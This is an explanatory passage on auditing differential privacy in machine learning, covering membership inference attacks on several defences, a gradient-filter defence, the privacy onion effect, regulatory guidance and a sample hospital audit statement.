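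The heuristic can also be too low. Adding a penalty on large weights to a linear loss raised the true ε to at least 2.274 in one case where the heuristic gave 2.222. In a more extreme example, with a model and dataset designed to store every training step in the final weights, the audit reached the standard ε, far above the heuristic. Steinke and colleagues think such behaviour is unlikely in practice, but they have no proof that ordinary networks avoid it. A developer can therefore use the heuristic to choose training settings, but the ε they report as a guarantee has to be the standard one.

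## Deciding whether a low audit result means low risk

A lower bound near zero can mean that an algorithm leaks little, or that the attack missed the leakage. If a proof guarantees a small ε, it matters little which is true. But many defences have no proof, or a proven ε so large that it rules out almost nothing. The low audit result is then the main evidence that people's data is safe, so the auditor has to judge whether a better attack would have found more leakage.

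### Five defences that looked private

In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr tested five methods of training an image classifier. The methods seemed to protect the training data, but none had a privacy proof.

- HAMP, described earlier, hides the model's real confidence scores.
- RelaxLoss stops training from pushing the average loss below a set level.
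- SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data. It then trains a final model to copy their predictions, using for each record only the models that did not train on it.
- Data-free knowledge distillation (DFKD) trains the final model only on synthetic images, which a model trained on the private data has labelled.
- Self-supervised learning learns to represent images without using their labels, then adds a simple classifier. The team tested two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.

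Aerni and colleagues found three common faults in evaluations of such defences. Researchers pooled the results for all records, used attacks that were weak or not adapted to the defence, and compared their defence with versions of DP-SGD that had poor accuracy.

Pooling audit results across images can hide how exposed a single image is. In an experiment with 20,000 undefended models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10, LiRA's pooled true positive rate was about 4% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but its rate for the most vulnerable image was 99.9%. The most vulnerable images included pictures of people labelled "truck" and a boat on land.

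Training 20,000 models for every defence is impractical, so the team planted 500 canaries that resembled the most vulnerable images and trained 64 models, each with a random half of the canaries. On undefended models, mislabelled canaries gave nearly the same result as the single most vulnerable image. The 500 most vulnerable real images would have been a worse choice, because their pooled true positive rate was only 63%.

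### Attacks and canaries adapted to each defence

Mislabelled images worked well as canaries against HAMP, RelaxLoss and DFKD. The first stage of self-supervised learning ignores labels, which makes mislabelled images useless there, so the team planted images from another dataset, ImageNet. Self-supervised training also teaches a model to represent altered copies of the same image similarly, so in the team's revised attack, the attacker checks whether the copies' representations are unusually close. For MoCo, using this attack on the part of the model that produces the representations raised the pooled true positive rate from 2.0% to 23.6%. The ImageNet canaries raised it to 65.0%.

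SELENA's developers proved that its 25 models reveal nothing about a record's membership if the attacker queries them only on that record, but the proof does not cover queries on similar records. Suppose the training data contains a mislabelled picture of a cat and a near-identical picture. When SELENA predicts a label for the second picture, it uses some models that were trained on the first, and these output the first picture's wrong label. An attack using mislabelled canaries alone had a true positive rate of 13.8%, and adding duplicates raised it to 52.7%. Each duplicate was in the training data only half the time. When the duplicates were always present, the rate was 99.7%. Aerni and colleagues found similar pairs in CIFAR-10, although SELENA's developers had thought such pairs unlikely in practice.

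The table gives true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The last column uses different records and, for HAMP and self-supervised learning, a different attack.

| Method | Test accuracy | Standard attack, ordinary images | Adapted attack, canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
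| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| DFKD | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |
| No defence | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100.0% |

The older kind of evaluation missed most of the leakage and also ranked the defences wrongly. DFKD looked the safest of the five, but it leaked the second most about the canaries, after RelaxLoss. Some researchers had argued that methods like DFKD were private because their synthetic images did not look like the training images.

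### DP-SGD with almost no guarantee

Earlier evaluations compared these defences with DP-SGD at a proven ε of about 4 to 8, where accuracy on CIFAR-10 is low. Aerni and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair because the other defences have no guarantee. They instead tuned DP-SGD for accuracy and let ε grow. The medium-accuracy version had a proven ε above 3,000 and the high-accuracy version above 100 million, so neither guarantee is meaningful in practice. Yet HAMP, the best of the five defences, leaked about ten times as much as the medium-accuracy version at nearly the same accuracy.

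The low 2.7% result for DP-SGD could also mean either that the model leaks little or that the attack was too weak. The team tried three kinds of canary and reported the best result, but they used the standard attack on the final model because they knew of no better one. A proven ε of 3,000 would not rule out a future attack that identifies every canary. The comparison is good evidence that clipping and a little noise resist current attacks better than the five alternatives, but it covers only one dataset. DP-SGD also lost its advantage when the team pushed its accuracy to nearly 92%.

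Later work on defences has adopted parts of this critique. *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025), on a defence based on targeted obfuscation, likewise recommends that evaluations focus on vulnerable records and report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. Modi and colleagues tested their own defence with the attack that broke HAMP.

### A filter that lowers the audited ε

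Modi and colleagues propose treating the empirical lower bound as something that developers should try to reduce, alongside the proven upper bound. Their filter for DP-SGD works as follows:

1. Whenever a record enters a batch, give it a score based on the current model. The usual score is the largest entry in the record's gradient.
2. After each epoch, mark the five highest-scoring records in each class.
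3. Replace the gradients of marked records with zero for the rest of training.

Over 100 epochs, this drops 5,000 images, or 8.3% of the MNIST training set and 10% of CIFAR-10's.

The filter leaves the proven ε unchanged because two datasets that differ in one record still differ in one record after filtering. Suppose the filter drops the two highest scores. Without the record z, the scores are 9, 7, 4 and 2, and the filter leaves 4 and 2. With z, which scores 8, the filter drops 9 and 8 and leaves 7, 4 and 2. The filtered datasets differ only in the record that scored 7.

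At each step, the usual proof for DP-SGD treats earlier outputs as known and requires only that the two current datasets differ in one record, which can change from step to step. The argument works because each record's score depends only on that record and on a model that is already private. If the filter compared each record with the batch average, adding one record could change every score, and the filter might drop completely different records from the two datasets.

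The example also shows why the proof cannot give a smaller ε. Whether the record that scored 7 stays in the training data depends on whether z is present, so an attacker might learn about z by looking for that other record.

Standard canaries are extreme records with large gradients, so the filter tends to find them early. The table compares the earlier lower bounds at a proven ε of 10 with those for the filtered method.

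| Canary | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, filter | MNIST, no filter | MNIST, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled image | 0.47 | 0 | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Image altered to fool the model | 1.14 | 0.07 | 3.03 | 0 |
| Pattern along the direction in which the data vary least | 2.93 | 0 | 3.46 | 0 |

In most settings, the filter lowered accuracy by at most about 1.5 percentage points. The exception was Purchase at a proven ε of 10, where accuracy fell from 87.7% to 83.1%.

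These bounds use the statistical shortcuts described earlier. In stricter audits, the bounds without the filter were often zero too, so those audits could not have detected any benefit. Results also varied between experiments with similar filter settings. With a blank canary on CIFAR-10, three such experiments gave bounds of 0, 0.36 and 0.43, while one without the filter gave 0.46. The evidence is clearer on MNIST, where audits using 1,000 models gave bounds of 4.01 without the filter and 0.09 with it.

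### Attempts to get past the filter

Modi and colleagues first tried the label-only attack that broke HAMP, using 500 mislabelled canaries and training without differential privacy. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its true positive rate was 0.95%, compared with 28.5% against HAMP, so the filter does more than hide confidence scores. But this rate averages over all the canaries, and it would be about the same if just under 1% of them escaped the filter and the attack identified those every time.

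They then designed a canary to evade the filter. Before training, they adjusted an image's pixels to give it a low loss under its wrong label, with a penalty whenever its gradient exceeded the filter's threshold. At best, this delayed the canary's removal from about epoch 6 to epoch 17 of 100. It also made the canary harder for the audit to detect, reducing the lower bound from 2.45 to 1.96 without the filter and from 0.65 to 0 with it.

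This attempt failed to break the defence, but it was not a very strong test. The researchers could not compute how each pixel would affect the canary's loss after training, so they substituted the loss before training. A canary that the untrained model already fits may have little effect on the model during training. A better test would need a record that the model memorises slowly and whose gradient is never among the largest in its class.

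Attackers who could plant gradients directly did get past the filter. The 500 gradients that Modi and colleagues planted together were just below the filter's threshold, and the group's lower bound was 27.26 with or without the filter. This is the highest value their method can give with 400 models, so the attack was right every time.

Another attack used the filter to expose the data it was meant to protect. The researchers planted 500 gradients of size 1 and 600 of size 5/6 in the opposite direction, so that the two groups cancelled out. The filter removed the larger gradients, leaving nothing to cancel the smaller ones. This raised the group's lower bound from 4.43 to 27.26.

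These figures cover whole groups, so they do not show that the filter increases the leakage of any single record. The attacker also had to know the filter's settings. The team could not reproduce the cancellation with ordinary inputs, because they could not control the size of the gradients throughout training.

### Which records the filter removes

The filter looks for unusual records, which members of small groups often have. Modi and colleagues tested this on the coloured digits mentioned earlier by varying how many images in each class had the less common colour.

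| Share with the common colour | Common-colour images removed | Rare-colour images removed |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 1.1–1.2% | 100% |
| 95% | 0.3–0.6% | 21–28% |
| 90% | 0.5–0.8% | 9–12% |
| 75% | 0.8–1.1% | 3–4% |

In the most unequal dataset, the filter removed every image from the minority groups, and it generally reduced the model's accuracy more for minorities than for the majority. In a hospital, such a filter could protect patients with a rare condition by leaving out their records, but the model might then work badly for the next patient with that condition. The researchers consider the effect mild when minority groups are large enough or the filter drops few records. They also argue that any method with a low audited ε must limit how much a model memorises about minorities, because those records are the easiest to detect.

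### The privacy onion effect

Removing the most exposed records can make other records easier to detect. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, scored every CIFAR-10 image with LiRA, removed the 5,000 most vulnerable and trained new models on the other 45,000. On the original models, the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.01% was 1.5% for all the images and 0.1% for the 45,000 that were kept. The team therefore expected a rate of about 0.1% on the new models, but it was 0.6% because other images had become vulnerable.

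The team ruled out several explanations. Noise was not the cause, because the scores came from 200,000 models and two independent halves of these agreed almost perfectly. The smaller dataset was not the cause either, because removing 5,000 random images left the attack just as effective. The team also tested whether the model had used freed capacity to memorise other images. They ruled this out by filling the gap with 5,000 randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100, which left the remaining CIFAR-10 images just as exposed.

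The best explanation is that unusual records hide similar ones. If a dataset contains several odd pictures of frogs, removing the oddest makes the next one stand out more. Removing ten chosen images raised the attack's accuracy on one other image from 66% to 81%. For ten images from the second layer, removing 25 chosen images for each had more than half the effect of removing all 5,000.

An audit of individual records applies only to the exact dataset it tested. If the most exposed patients see their results and ask a hospital to delete their data, retraining the model without that data could increase the risk for patients whose results had looked safe. Carlini and colleagues add that an attacker who can request deletions could choose ones that expose a particular person.

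Modi and colleagues checked whether their filter exposes anyone else. They trained 1,000 MNIST models, half of them with a blank canary, and recorded the final loss on every other training image. None of these images revealed the canary's presence nearly as well as the canary itself had without the filter. When they chose thresholds on separate models, the bound for the most revealing image was zero.

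This tests whether information about the canary passes to another record, as in the example of the record that scored 7. The researchers tested each image separately, so an attack that combined many of them might find more. The test does not measure the onion effect, because all the other images stayed in the training set. To measure that effect, an auditor would have to add and remove those images too, and check whether the filter makes their own membership easier to detect.

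### The audited bound as a design target

Modi and colleagues give several reasons for using the audited bound as a target. An audit can use the same access that real attackers have. Auditors have tested DP-SGD almost exclusively, so a new algorithm that passes their tests can reveal gaps in those tests. And if repeated attempts to break an algorithm fail, theorists have good reason to look for a tighter proof. Modi and colleagues state that a low audited ε does not guarantee protection against all attacks and will change as attacks improve. They say their own results mean either that the filter lowers the true ε or that the field needs new tests.

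The current evidence does not settle whether a low audit result means low risk. The filter removes unusual records, and auditors choose canaries because they are unusual. A low bound on standard canaries therefore mainly confirms that the filter catches them. It provides little evidence about vulnerable records that escape the filter, and the onion effect gives a reason to expect that such records exist. Auditors would learn more by looking for the most vulnerable records among those the filter keeps.

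The filter has an advantage over HAMP and similar defences, because DP-SGD's guarantee still applies if the filter doesn't help. A developer can reasonably use it as an extra precaution after checking its effect on minorities. But if the proven ε is 10 and the audited ε is 0, the developer can only promise a limit of 10.

### Guidance from NIST and the EDPB

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its final guidance on differential privacy, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). The guidelines are meant to help practitioners of all backgrounds assess differentially private software, and they describe several "privacy hazards", common pitfalls in putting the mathematics into practice. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software will make it impossible to re-identify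 anyone in a database, and says the guidelines should help organisations think more consistently about such claims.

In Europe, data protection law applies only to personal data, so a developer may want to show that a model is anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) tells national authorities to review the developer's documentation and lists methods developers may use to support the claim, including assurance that the model resists state-of-the-art attacks. The list is neither compulsory nor complete.

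According to an April 2025 summary of the standard presented by the EDPB secretariat, a model can be anonymous if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from it directly or obtain such data through queries. Relevant evidence includes internal or external audits and tests of resistance to membership inference, attribute inference (working out an unknown detail about a person), regurgitation of training data and reconstruction of records.

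Whether the terms "very unlikely" and "state of the art" apply depends on which attacks the developer tried. An authority that receives only a low score cannot judge either, so the documentation has to describe the audit.

### What an audit statement should contain

The following statement is for an imaginary hospital that trained a model on scans from 40,000 patients.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
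| Proven upper bound | ε = 8 at δ = 0.00001, for DP-SGD with randomly sampled batches |
| Unit | one patient with all their scans, added or removed |
| Attacker | sees the final weights and knows the training settings and all other patients' data, but does not see the updates |
| Canaries | three kinds tried; a mislabelled scan was the most detectable in preliminary models, which the auditor then discarded |
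| Attack | loss on the canary, with a threshold fixed on the preliminary models |
| Runs | 500 new models with the canary and 500 without; 150 detections and 5 false alarms |
| Lower bound | ε ≥ 2.4 with 95% confidence, from the direct formula; a perfect attack would have given 4.9 |
| Individual patients | AUC above 0.75 for 120 patients (0.3%), where chance alone would produce none; AUC of 0.52 for all patients pooled |
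| Method for individual patients | 400 further models, each trained on a random half of the patients; half of these models selected each patient's most exposed scan and the other half scored it |
| Validity | applies to this dataset; repeat if the hospital adds or removes patients |

The counts give an upper limit of 2.3% on the false positive rate and a lower limit of 26% on the true positive rate. Dividing the second by the first and taking the natural logarithm gives a lower bound on ε of 2.4. If the proof and the code are right, the true ε is between 2.4 and 8. Even a perfect attack could not have given a lower bound of 8 in this audit, so the gap is no reason to think the proof is loose. A critic could repeat the audit with a better canary or more access.

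The hospital could instead have written, "A membership inference attack was 51% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, so the privacy risk is low." This could be true of the same model, but it leaves out the 120 patients who are much easier to identify than the rest. A reader also couldn't tell whether the attacker had the weights or only predicted labels, or whether anyone had looked for the most vulnerable records.

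Combining the average with other measures hides even more. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) rates medical models with a "Security Posture Score", a weighted combination of the model's resistance to membership inference, its resistance to two kinds of manipulated input, and how well its stated probabilities match real outcomes. The membership part is based on the attack's overall accuracy. A hospital could therefore improve its score by making the model's probabilities more accurate, even if the model began to leak more about its patients.
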